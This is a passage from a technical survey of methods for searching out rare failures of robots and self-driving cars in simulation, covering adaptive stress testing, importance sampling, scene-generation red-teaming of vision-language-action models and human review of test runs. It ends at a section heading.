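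The backward algorithm can train a network to cause a failure in a slow simulator, using a single example path found in a fast one. Training starts ten steps before the end of the example, so the network only has to learn how to cause a failure in the last few steps. When it succeeds, the starting point moves back four steps, and this continues until the network can cause a failure from the beginning. The network can depart from the example, which lets it correct for differences between the simulators. Some failures exist only because the fast simulator is inaccurate. To reject these without much computation, the program limits the training at each starting point and drops an example after moving back five times in a row without a failure.

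The researchers tested a simple driver model at a pedestrian crossing, with four kinds of difference between the fast and slow simulators. They counted the simulation steps needed to find a collision:

| What the fast simulator simplified | Slow steps, direct search | Slow steps, backward algorithm | Slow steps, reusing the fast simulator's network | Fast steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
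| Rounded state values | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No tracking of the pedestrian between measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No detailed laser-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

Koren and colleagues measure the savings in slow steps only. If fast steps are also counted, the method with a new network saves time in all four cases only when a slow step takes more than about 4.3 times as long as a fast one. Real differences are often far larger. In DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, the method took ten hours to find a collision after 4,060 steps, or about nine seconds a step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days.

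Each entry in the table is a single result without a range, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Reusing the network from the fast simulator was quicker in every case the table shows, but in other trials it found no failure while a new network did. Koren and colleagues suggest trying the old network first and starting again with a new one if that finds no failure. They acknowledge that a search which starts from the fast simulator's failures may miss failures that have no counterpart in that simulator. This matters most when the tester wants to examine the detailed parts of the slower simulator, such as its camera images.

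### Sampling around known failures

All the searches described so far look for one best path per starting situation. Lipkis and Agogino point out that with enough training, the highest-scoring paths will all be slight variations of the best one. They therefore use the paths that AST finds as the basis for importance sampling, which produces many failures and estimates their probability.

Lipkis and Agogino build the altered disturbance model for importance sampling by shifting the original model to centre it on the AST path. In the three-push example, the most likely failure path is (1,1,1). If the tester adds 1 newton to every random push, the share of runs that end in a fall rises from 4.2% to half, and each fall has a weight of at most 0.22. The weighted average is still 4.2%, and random simulation would need about eleven times as many runs to estimate it with the same precision. This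 advantage grows as failures become rarer.

The weights can become unstable when a failure is much more likely under the original model than under the shifted one. Lipkis and Agogino reduce this risk by drawing from the original model with a small probability ε at each step, which limits the weight of a single step to 1/ε. But the weights of all the steps multiply, so with ε = 0.1 and 50 steps, the limit for a whole run is 10^50, which is too high to be useful. If the tester instead chose between the two models once per run, with the same ε, no run could have a weight above 10.

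When AST has found several distinct failures, the program picks one at random for each run and samples around it. It must not switch between them within a run. If one failure path pushes the robot steadily left and another steadily right, a mixture of the two would tend to leave it upright.

A policy can replace a set of paths, since a single network can store several ways to fail. Lipkis and Agogino tried this on a simplified runway problem in which the true probability of failure was 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training samples and 10 million further ones, they estimated it at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Random simulation would need about 7.5 trillion runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. The estimate is close to the true value, although its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 × 10⁻¹³ to 6 × 10⁻¹³. On a real system, the tester has no known answer to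 compare it with. If AST has missed a whole type of failure, the samples will probably miss it too, and the estimate will then be too low. Lipkis and Agogino suggest also running ordinary Monte Carlo simulation to get an upper limit on the overall probability.

### Searching over the scene

Many robot failures depend more on conditions fixed before the run starts, such as the weight of an object or the position of a lamp, than on a sequence of events. For these failures, the tester chooses a few numbers per run instead of a disturbance at every step, and can try to map the conditions in which the robot fails.

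Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested scripted robot arms that pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. A run succeeded if the object came to rest within 3 centimetres of its target in 15 seconds, without a collision. For the main arm, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper, eight variables described each scene: friction, mass, how far the centre of mass was off centre, size, error in the joint positions, number of obstacles, shape and placement.

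In the first stage of the search, Kim spread 10,000 runs evenly over the parameter ranges for the Franka and did the same for a second arm with a suction gripper. The program then divided the range of each numerical object property, and of the joint error, into ten bins and kept the bins in which the Franka succeeded in 30% to 70% of runs. In the second stage, Kim ran the Franka another 10,000 times within the remaining ranges, reasoning that runs near the boundary between success and failure are the most informative.

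The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of runs in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. Kim fitted a statistical model that predicts failure from the scene, and measured the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random failed run than to a random successful one. This chance rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both stages. The improvement is small. Kim also attributes the 0.754 to the first stage in one place and to 20,000 evenly spread runs in another. If the first description is right, the improvement may come from having twice as much data. Kim reports that the second stage covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, though sampling evenly within the same ranges should have covered about 40%.

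The weak result may come from judging each parameter separately. Suppose the arm always succeeds with high friction and always fails with low friction, and the scenes are split evenly between the two. Every mass bin then has a 50% success rate, although mass has no effect and no scene is near the boundary.

Kim's model also gives a formula for the friction μ at which the Franka succeeds half of the time with an object of mass m in kilograms:

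$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

An operator could use such a formula to decide which objects the arm may handle. For 0.1 kilograms it gives 0.43, which matches the value Kim reports. For 1 kilogram it gives 0.82, but Kim reports 0.62, so anyone using these limits should recalculate them from the data.

The two-stage method also needs a system that succeeds some of the time. Kim ran seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on 68 other scenes. All of them failed every time, although one had succeeded in 97.65% of runs in a different simulator. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenes, which Kim takes as evidence that the test set-up worked. But a script presumably doesn't depend on the camera images, so its success doesn't rule out a mismatch between the simulator's images and those the models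 were trained on.

### Searching for different failures

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a method that searches directly for variety. It tests vision-language-action models in scenes described by 25 numbers, including the positions of the objects, camera and light and the colour of the table. If a new scene doesn't match the instruction, for example because a bowl described as next to the plate is far from it, the program moves the objects as little as possible to make the scene match. Other researchers have tested robots that use these models by changing the shapes of objects, editing camera images or rewording instructions.

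A quality-diversity search keeps the worst failure of each kind instead of the worst overall. Q-DEG defines the kind by recording the activity in the model's last layer before it chooses its first action, then reducing this to two numbers that place the scene in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. It aims to fill as many cells as possible with scenes that have a high failure rate. An optimiser called CMA-ES proposes eight scenes at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts the distribution towards those that scored best. A scene's score is its failure rate minus a threshold for its cell, and the threshold rises as the search finds more failures there. Further failures of the same kind therefore score lower and lower, and the search moves on. When the search stops improving, it restarts from a scene already in the grid.

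Q-DEG runs each scene four times and scores it zero if all four runs fail. Zhao and colleagues do this because they later train the model on its own successes in difficult scenes. A tester who only wants to find failures should reconsider the rule. If the robot succeeds in 10% of runs of a scene, all four runs will fail about two-thirds of the time, so the search will usually discard that scene. A scene with a 90% success rate has a 34% chance of at least one failure in four runs and may enter the grid as difficult.

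Zhao and colleagues used 3,200 runs per model to compare Q-DEG with random changes around the standard scenes and with CMA-ES without the grid. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the models sometimes failed, although the models succeeded in 96% to 98% of runs on the standard scenes. Q-DEG's scenes differed more from one another, as measured by a separate image model. CMA-ES found about as many scenes as Q-DEG for two of the three models, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For the most robust model, Q-DEG found the most scenes. Sampling evenly over the whole range of scenes found an average of only 0, 29 and 179 usable scenes for the three models, because the robots nearly always failed in such unusual conditions.

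Training on the successful runs from Q-DEG raised the average success rate over the standard and difficult scenes from 67% to 81% for one model and from 61% to 79% for another, but only from 52% to 56% for the third. All three became slightly worse on the standard scenes. This supports the claim that varied failures are useful for training, though the benefit depends heavily on the model. Neither Q-DEG nor ROBOGATE accounts for how likely a scene is in practice, so a tester has to judge that separately.

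### Which method to use

Every method here scores runs with a rule that someone wrote before the search. The rule measures the distance between aircraft, or checks whether a pedestrian was hit or an object is in the right place. A search can use human labels instead of such a rule, as described later, but it still needs an algorithm to choose the runs.

Tree search is a sensible default for events that unfold during a run, because it needs the least access to the simulator. Other situations favour other methods:

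| Situation | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances at every step, and control over seeds only | Tree search over seeds | A new search for every starting situation |
| Disturbances at every step, many starting situations and cheap runs | Deep reinforcement learning with a recurrent network | Thousands of runs for training |
| No useful miss distance | Go-Explore | More specialised to set up |
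| A slow simulator and a faster approximation of it | Backward algorithm | May miss failures that the fast simulator can't produce |
| A new version of a system and an old one | Differential AST | Doesn't show which version is safer overall |
| Some failures already found, and a need for more of them or for their probability | Importance sampling around those failures | Too low an estimate if a type of failure is missing |
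| A few fixed scene parameters, and a need for a map of safe conditions | Even sampling, then more runs near the boundary | Little proven benefit over even sampling alone |
| Many fixed scene parameters, and a need for variety | Quality-diversity search | Ignores how likely each scene is |

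## Finding out what the written failure criterion leaves out

An AST search uses the written failure criterion to detect that a run has failed, to compute the miss distance, and to decide when to end a run. An error in the criterion affects each of these differently.

### Where the criterion enters the search

The simulator returns the failure signal when a run enters the failure set E. Without this signal, no run can receive the reward for a failure, and the search returns a likely run with a small miss distance instead. If the criterion is too narrow, the search treats real failures as successes, and if it is too broad, the search returns normal deliveries as failures.

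Without a miss distance, the rewards don't show which harmless runs came closest to failing. A miss distance that is too narrow covers only some of the failures in E. If E contains collisions and spills but the miss distance is the gap between the robot and the nearest person, a run in which the robot brakes hard in an empty aisle and the soup reaches the rim of the bowl gets a poor score. A miss distance that is too broad treats harmless situations as near misses. If it measures the gap to any object, including the table where the robot has to stop, every successful delivery looks like a near collision.

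The score also depends on when the simulator measures the distance. The pedestrian crossing test described earlier used the distance at the end of the run, so a car that passes 20 centimetres from a pedestrian and then drives on for 30 metres scores as if it had never come close. Lipkis and Agogino avoid this by using the smallest distance at any point in the run.

The third place is the rule that ends a run. AST requires the last state of a failure path to lie in E. If the simulator doesn't stop at a failure, the robot can hit a diner at step 20, back away and finish outside E, and the run counts as a success. Lipkis and Agogino therefore treat failure states as absorbing, meaning the simulation can't leave them.

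A criterion that is too narrow lets the run continue past the real harm. The robot may spill soup at step 15, a diner may jump back from the spill, and the robot may then hit the diner. The diner's sudden movement seems to have caused the collision that ends the run, and an engineer could easily overlook the spill. A criterion that is too broad ends the run too soon. If any contact with a chair counts as a failure, the search never reaches the moment when the displaced chair trips a waiter.

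### The three pushes again

In the earlier example, a robot receives three random pushes and tips over if they sum to at least 3 newtons. The most likely failure path is (1,1,1). Suppose that the real harm is a spill, which happens whenever a single push is at least 2.5 newtons. One push reaches that size with a probability of 0.62%, so the probability of a spill in a run is

$$1-(1-0.0062)^3 \approx 1.9\%.$$

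A search for a sum of 3 still returns (1,1,1), which spills nothing. More computing time can't fix this, because (1,1,1) is the right answer to the problem as the tester wrote it. The rule is also a poor filter for random runs. It misses about 55% of the runs with a spill, and about 80% of the runs it flags have no spill.

The miss distance is also a poor guide for the search. The path (2.4, −1, −1) comes within 0.1 newtons of a spill, but its sum is 2.6 newtons short of the threshold. The path (1.4, 1.4, 0) is 0.2 newtons short, although neither of its two pushes is close to causing a spill.

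Adding spills to E doesn't solve the problem by itself. The most likely path with a spill has a single push of 2.5 newtons, and its density is about a fifth that of (1,1,1). A search for the most likely failure of either kind therefore still returns (1,1,1). To find the spill, the tester has to run a separate search in which spills are the only failure, or use a method that looks for different kinds of failure.

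### Drivers' lanes and people's ratings

Researchers who test self-driving cars in simulation often use the out-of-bounds rule, under which a car fails if it leaves its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with the judgement of 50 people. They watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on an ordinary screen and then through a virtual reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each setting they rated one drive without obstacles and one with them, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In CARLA they also rated drives in which they controlled the car's speed from a keyboard while the software steered.

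Participants rated drives that passed the rule as safer than drives that failed it (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁴), but the match was loose. A randomly chosen rating of a passing drive was higher than one of a failing drive about 66% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for a rule unrelated to safety. The study's p-values are probably too small, because the statistical test treats all ratings as independent although each person gave more than a dozen.

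When the car left its lane, participants rated the drive as much less safe if there were obstacles (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁶). The rule doesn't distinguish between a car that drifts onto empty grass and one that hits a post. For drives that stayed in the lane, the effect of obstacles was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.06), though there may still be one. The headset made no significant difference (p = 0.16).

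Participants felt safer when they could control the speed (p = 0.013), although obstacles lowered their ratings in these drives too. Birchler and colleagues suggest that people may distrust the software and feel safer with some control. The experiment can't separate this from two other explanations: participants could make the drive itself safer, for instance by slowing down at a stop sign, and they had already seen what the car tended to do. One wrote that they knew where the trouble spots were and could compensate.

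Participants' comments show more directly what the rule leaves out. They complained that cars ignored stop signs, took bends too fast, didn't slow down for speed bumps and followed other vehicles too closely. A car can do all of this without leaving its lane. Birchler and colleagues describe two such drives that pass the test. In CARLA, a car drives through a red light, and in BeamNG.tech, a car ignores a speed bump at 50 kilometres per hour and heads for solid posts. These drives motivated the study, and participants didn't rate them. The researchers note that the light may have turned red only after the car's software had analysed the scene.

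The participants weren't typical road users, since 37 of the 50 came from computer science. The study is good evidence that lane-keeping covers only part of what people mean by safe driving, but it doesn't reliably measure how often the rule passes an unsafe drive.

### Robot arms that pass but perform badly

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) gives such a count for a different kind of rule. Valle, Lu and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models on simulated robot arms. In one task, the robot passed if it lifted the correct object at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive video frames. Each model attempted 500 scenes. Two engineers then watched the passing runs and rated their quality, and a third settled disagreements.

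| Model | Pick-up runs that passed | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| π₀ | 161 | 51 | 26 | 84 |
| SpatialVLA | 191 | 132 | 31 | 28 |
| Total | 384 | 201 | 66 | 117 |

The engineers rated 117 of the 384 successful runs, or 30%, as low quality. Under their guidelines, this rating was only for runs with long delays, several drops or repeated failed attempts. It included runs in which the robot lifted the object, dropped it and never picked it up again. Such a run passes because the rule checks only five frames.

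The ratings also change how the models compare. By the rule, π₀ had 161 successes and SpatialVLA had 191, but SpatialVLA had more than twice as many high-quality runs as π₀. An engineer who chose between them by success rate would miss most of this difference.

In another task, the robot had to move one object to within 5 centimetres of another. The engineers rated 108 of the 233 successful runs as low quality, some because the object ended up in a different orientation. Valle and colleagues point out that an open bottle of water could spill this way, which a rule about distance can't detect.

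The rule also passed 79 runs that shouldn't have counted as successes, for example because the object was already in place at the start. Almost all of these came from the two tasks in which the robot had to put one object in or on another, and they made up about a fifth of the passes in those tasks. A tester can prevent this error without asking anyone, by checking that the starting state doesn't already meet the success condition.

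A low-quality run isn't necessarily a failure, since a factory may tolerate a robot that needs three attempts. But the two engineers agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.85), so the ratings weren't arbitrary. The written guidelines probably helped them agree, and parts of those guidelines could become rules. For example, a simulator can count drops and failed attempts. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026), which tested vision-language models as judges on these videos, notes that such rules are specific to one task, so a tester has to write new ones for each task.

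### Crashes that the car couldn't avoid

A failure criterion can also include too much. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used AST on two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. A run counted as a failure if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. The search returned 25 failures, the maximum the researchers had asked for. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to the lead car after it had stopped well before the crossing, and the car could have done nothing to prevent this.

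These failures are partly due to the disturbance model. Real pedestrians rarely walk into a stationary car, so a more realistic model would make such paths less likely. The researchers instead changed the reward in two ways.

The first change narrows the failure set to collisions for which the car is at fault. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance and the proper response when a vehicle gets closer than that. For a car that approaches a pedestrian in its lane at speed v, can brake at a rate b and has no reaction delay, the safe distance is

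$$d=\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Stopping from 11.1 metres per second takes about 9 metres when braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. The program classifies each time step as proper or improper, and a collision belongs to the new failure set only if the share of improper steps exceeds a chosen limit.

In a test with one pedestrian, most collisions found by the ordinary search weren't the car's fault. With the new failure set, the car behaved improperly for part of every recorded collision run, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them. This was expected, because the reward required improper behaviour. Better evidence of the method's value is that it found a failure an engineer can act on, in which sensor noise caused the car to keep driving as a pedestrian stepped in front of it.

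Corso and colleagues also replaced the miss distance, the gap between car and pedestrian, with the share of improper steps, assuming that runs with more improper driving are closer to a collision. However, their printed formula subtracts this share from the reward, which would steer the search away from improper driving. A tester who copies the method would need to reverse the sign.

The RSS rule can also make the criterion too narrow. A careful driver may slow down on seeing a child near the kerb, but the rule requires no response until the situation is already dangerous. The result also depends on the assumed numbers. If the tester halves the assumed braking rate, the safe distance doubles to 18 metres, and a car that starts braking 12 metres away no longer counts as responding properly.

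The second change, which needs no rule about fault, gives each new failure a reward that grows with the average distance between its track and the tracks of failures already found. With the same number of search iterations on the two-car test, AST again returned 25 failures. The lead car braked too little for a pedestrian in 4, the second car followed too closely in 6, and the pedestrian was still the cause in 15. This reward revealed two new types of failure, but more than half the results were still of no use to an engineer. The researchers left combining the two changes to future work.

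### What a tester can write down before asking people

Some criteria need no human ratings. They will catch only some failures, but each one a tester adds leaves fewer for people to find.

Criteria for collisions and physical limits, such as the restaurant robot's speed limit, are the easiest to write. A tester can also limit jerky movement, which often accompanies poor performance. Valle and colleagues measured how much the velocity of the robot's gripper changed from one step to the next and compared this with the engineers' ratings. When the robot picked up objects, jerkier runs tended to get lower ratings, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 across the three models. When it moved one object near another, the correlations were only 0.07, 0.38 and 0.42. A smooth movement can still leave a bottle on its side, so a limit on jerkiness can't replace a check of the final orientation.

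Temporal logic can express requirements about the order and timing of events. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary conditions, and defines them exactly so that a computer can check the requirements. For example, the requirement that Chur and colleagues give for loading food becomes "the robot stays still until staff confirm the order". A rule that the robot eventually reaches the table needs a time limit, because otherwise no finite run could break it; the robot could still arrive after the run ends.

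These rules also provide a miss distance, called robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks it, but robustness can guide a search badly. For the rule against near mid-air collisions, with its limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the robustness at each moment is the larger of the two margins. At 5,000 feet horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margins are 4,500 and 50, so the robustness is 4,500. A disturbance that cuts the vertical separation to 110 feet doesn't change it. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes remedies such as rescaling the variables or optimising each one separately. None of them helps with events that nobody thought to include in the rule or that the simulator doesn't record, such as spilt soup in a simulator that doesn't model liquids.

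Metamorphic testing is useful when a tester can't say what the right behaviour is but may still know how two runs should relate. If a chair moves slightly in a corner far from the robot's route, the robot should still take about the same route. If the floor becomes more slippery, the robot shouldn't drive faster. The tester runs both versions with the same disturbances and flags a failure when the difference exceeds a tolerance. This can expose strange behaviour, but it misses faults that appear in both runs, such as a robot always cutting between parents and their children. A tolerance that is too tight also produces false alarms, for instance when two routes are equally good and a tiny change makes the robot switch between them.

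The fourth option is to compare the robot with a baseline such as its previous version, as differential AST does. This helps with unavoidable crashes, because the baseline will usually crash in the same situations. But it misses every fault the two systems share, such as hovering behind diners' shoulders. The comparison also still needs a measure of failure for each system, so it misses spills if the measure doesn't include them.

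### The case for a fixed rule

One objection to revising the criterion is that a fixed rule makes tests repeatable. The same recorded run always gets the same verdict, so engineers can test two versions of the software against the same standard. Chur and colleagues list repeatability and automated regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken anything, among the main benefits of simulation. If the criterion changes along with the software, a rise in failures may come from either. A fixed rule is also easier to audit, because a regulator can read it and recompute every verdict. The effect of speed control in the study by Birchler and colleagues suggests that people's ratings can't be recomputed this way.

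A tester who can revise the criterion after seeing the results can also remove inconvenient failures. Restricting E to crashes that are the car's fault removes useless results, but it would also let a manufacturer exclude crashes that the public considers the manufacturer's responsibility. This is a strong reason to record every change to the criterion and why it was made.

But a repeatable rule can still be wrong. The lifting rule will pass a robot that drops the object after five frames every time. Lipkis and Agogino warn that a related danger is that testers who steer a search towards the failures they expect may miss unknown ones, which could matter most.

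A reasonable compromise is to keep the fixed criterion for comparing software versions and deciding whether the software is acceptable, and to use people's judgement to find rules that the criterion lacks. When testers add a rule, they can give the criterion a new version number, replay the saved runs and report the results under both the old and new criteria. They also need to search again with the new rule, because the old criterion guided the search that produced the saved runs, and those runs may contain few or no examples of the newly defined failure.

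## Getting people to judge runs

People can watch only a small share of the runs, so the tester has to choose which ones to show them and what to ask about each one.

### The cost of finding a failure

If a fraction p of the runs that people review are failures, and each review takes t seconds, finding the first failure takes t/p seconds on average. With one failure in 10,000 runs and 30 seconds per review, that is about 83 hours. If the tester selects runs so that one in 20 is a failure, the average falls to 10 minutes. A 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about three times as long as the average.

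Selecting which runs people review also makes their verdicts more reliable. Suppose a program filters the runs so that one in 20 is a failure, up from one in 10,000. A reviewer who wrongly flags one normal run in 100 would then raise about one false alarm for every five real failures, instead of about 100 for every real failure. However, the program has to discard at least 99.8% of the runs to reach that rate, and reviewers can't correct it when it discards a failure because nobody watches the discarded runs.

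*Trial without Error* (2017) measured how long it took a person to label catastrophic actions by an agent (a program that learns by acting) playing the video game Pong. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. Four hours of labelling produced 120 examples of catastrophes, which were enough to train a model to recognise them. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred in only about one observation in 100,000. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous labelling.

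*Look Before You Leap* (2021) reduced the number of labels needed by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle it had to avoid. This only works when the tester already knows where the danger is. Labelling took about three hours for each of two simple simulated tasks and five hours for a third.

### What to ask about a run

Reviewers can judge single moments or whole runs. Judging a whole run is quick and can cover failures that develop over time, such as a robot that keeps circling a table, but it doesn't show when the run went wrong. Judging a single image shows when the failure happened, but some events aren't visible in one image. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to eat apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. An apple disappears when the agent eats it, so a model that learned from labels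 of single moments needed five consecutive images to detect that an apple had been eaten. A good compromise is to ask reviewers to judge the whole run and mark when it started to go wrong.

The simplest verdict is yes or no. A severity rating takes longer, but it shows which harmless runs came close to failing, so a later search can use it as a miss distance. The most detailed format that Rahtz and colleagues tried was the reward sketch, in which a person draws a curve over a video clip to rate every moment from −1 to 1. Agents trained on sketches ate two of the three apples on average, while those trained on the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" ate barely one. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the three labels gave the model few good examples, whereas a sketch also rates the approach to an apple. Severity ratings could help with rare failures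 in the same way, because near misses are more common than failures.

Sketches are too slow for routine use, though. Rahtz and colleagues report that a sketch takes about 90 seconds for each clip of 50 steps, which is less than a second of play, but their totals of 700 sketches in 10 hours imply about 51 seconds. Even at that speed, a one-minute delivery would take about an hour to sketch. Severity is also little help with failures that come without warning. When a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, to use Rahtz and colleagues' example, the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant.

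A third format is pairwise preference, in which the reviewer says which of two runs is worse. Reviewers then don't have to agree on what counts as a "3 out of 5" or a "4". But a preference doesn't show whether either run is a failure. And when one run in 10,000 fails, about 9,998 of every 10,000 random pairs contain no failure. Pairs are therefore more useful for ranking failures that reviewers have already found. A tester can also compare each run with a fixed example that the restaurant's staff consider barely acceptable.

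The form should start with an open question, such as "Would you let the robot do this in your restaurant?", to leave room for failures that nobody has named. Reviewers can then give a reason in their own words before they see a list of known failures, which should include "something else" and "can't tell". They shouldn't see whether the run met the written criterion, because that might influence their judgment. When several people describe the same problem, the tester can name it and try to write a rule for it. The apple experiment is weak evidence that people will find new failures this way, because the contractors were following instructions to give negative ratings near the edge and so were applying a definition that the researchers already had.

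### Who should judge, and what to do when they disagree

Different people notice different failures. An engineer may see that the robot has lost track of its position before anything bad happens. A waiter will see that the robot is blocking the kitchen door, and a diner can say whether having it wait behind their chair is unpleasant. Engineers are the best choice for finding causes, but a panel is likely to miss the failures that are hardest to write down if it includes nobody who would share the room with the robot.

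A panel also makes the results depend less on one person's habits. In the apple experiment, a single contractor drew all the sketches in each of the two rounds. This matters less when the instructions define what to look for, but with an open question the results would depend heavily on the contractor. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous and recommend using many reviewers in short sessions.

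The tester should save every verdict, with its reason and the marked moment, instead of only the majority's decision. If three out of ten diners find the robot's approach threatening, a majority vote records a success, but the restaurant would want to know about those three. Two reviewers may also disagree because one of them missed something. The tester can check by showing that reviewer the moment the other one marked and asking again. If they still disagree, they probably have different standards, and someone responsible for the robot has to decide which one applies.

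Reviewing every run twice doubles the work. Reviewing only the flagged runs a second time adds little work, and it can correct false alarms but can't catch failures that the first review missed. If one run in 20 is a failure, repeating the reviews of the flagged runs and a tenth of the others adds about 15% to the work.

### Learning from interventions

A reviewer can also watch a run live and take over when it is about to go wrong. Each intervention marks a dangerous moment and shows the robot a better action, but the reviewer has to watch constantly and react quickly. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) presents a system meant to reduce this burden. The system pauses the robot when it predicts a failure, and the reviewer confirms or rejects the prediction.

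FIRE trains a model to distinguish the person's actions from the robot's. The model gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the system predicts a failure after a set number of consecutive scores below 0.5. This number starts at 20 steps, or two seconds. If the person rejects a warning, the number rises by one. If the person has to stop the robot without a warning, the number falls by three, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

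A simulated robot arm reached a success rate of over 80% on three tasks within 50 minutes of running time. The warnings were better than chance in most tests, but they didn't consistently improve with more data. The method also requires slow tasks that the robot can safely pause.

FIRE needs no labelled failures to start, only demonstrations of the task and some runs by the robot. It can miss failures in which the robot's actions look like the person's. If the person relies on the warnings and stops watching, nobody will notice those failures. An intervention shows only that the person expected a failure, since intervening prevents it. In a simulator, the tester can check whether the person was right by replaying the run with the same seeds and no intervention.

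### Using the failures of weaker versions

When the final version of a robot rarely fails, failures of earlier versions can show which situations are difficult. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018) applied this idea to two simulated agents, a racing car that must not hit a wall and a humanoid that must not fall over. During training, they recorded the starting conditions of each run and whether it failed. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the final agent, their program draws a set of possible starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this with new sets until a run fails.

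The experiments covered five versions of each agent. For the car, random testing took a median of 1,000 runs to find a failure, and search with the predictor took 5. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 and 33. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was still 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

At 30 seconds per review, the humanoid results would reduce reviewing time from about 917 hours to 17 minutes. But the simulator in this study detected collisions and falls automatically, including in runs of the weaker versions. If people have to judge the runs, they also have to label the training data. With an early version that fails in one run in 20, collecting 100 failures would take 2,000 reviews, or about 17 hours. This would still save a lot of time, provided the final version fails in similar ways.

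The method therefore needs many known failures of weaker versions, but none of the final version. It misses failures that only a capable robot can reach. For example, an early restaurant robot that never gets to the table can't spill soup while serving it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

They found indirect evidence that this wasn't a serious problem in their tests. They used the predictor to estimate failure rates by importance sampling. Getting reliably within a factor of three of the true rate took 14 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. The estimates would have been much less accurate if the predictor had missed a large group of failures. However, each task had only one simple definition of failure, so the result provides little evidence about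 failures that the definition leaves out.

### Using a cheap system to choose tests of an expensive one

Sometimes each test takes a lot of time or money because it uses a real robot or a slow simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy that is easier to run, such as a simpler simulator, to choose which tests to run on this target system. In each round, the method first picks the scenarios that would add most to the range it has tested. It then predicts how severe the result of each would be on the target and keeps those above a threshold the tester set in advance. Finally, it sorts the remaining scenarios into groups and tests one from each.

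To predict the severity for a scenario x, the program looks at similar scenarios and calculates

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_i - \beta y_i\right) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j.$$

Here y is the severity on the proxy, and ŷ is the severity on the target predicted by a model trained on the target tests so far. The first sum covers n scenarios with both values, and the second covers k further scenarios with only the proxy value. The weight β is zero when the two values are unrelated. If their correlation is ρ, the proxy can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². The proxy can't correct a bias in the model of the target.

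This explains much of the difference between the results. On a driving task, the correlation was about 0.15, so the proxy could reduce the variance by only about 2%. The method found failures in 32% of 170 tests, compared with 21% to 23% for random selection. Without the proxy, it found failures in slightly more tests, 35%, but the failures were a little less varied. On a task of detecting vehicles in camera images, the correlation was about 0.5. The share of failures was 24% with the proxy and 14% when the program instead used the same number of extra predictions from the target model.

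The researchers also ran 30 tests with a real four-legged robot, which had to move at a commanded velocity. About 60% were failures, compared with 50% for an earlier method called BAMS. For the most severe failures, the shares were 20% and 0%. These are averages of only two trials. The researchers claim their method finds up to twice as many failures as others, but most of their comparisons show smaller gains.

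The robot's failures also show why people should look at the results. In some, the robot approached one of the cardboard boxes around the test area, and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. The score counted this as a failure to follow the command, but a person watching might well say the robot did the right thing.

The method needs only a few random tests and a severity score to start, not known failures. It misses scenarios that the program wrongly predicts to be harmless, and it can miss variety that the scenario description doesn't capture, such as a diner's reactions when the description contains only table positions. Parashar and colleagues didn't use human reviewers, but a tester could treat people's severity ratings as the target and the written criterion as a proxy that is easier to obtain. The proxy would help only if it correlated with the ratings, and it would help least with failures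 that the criterion leaves out.

### Labelling behaviour that hasn't happened

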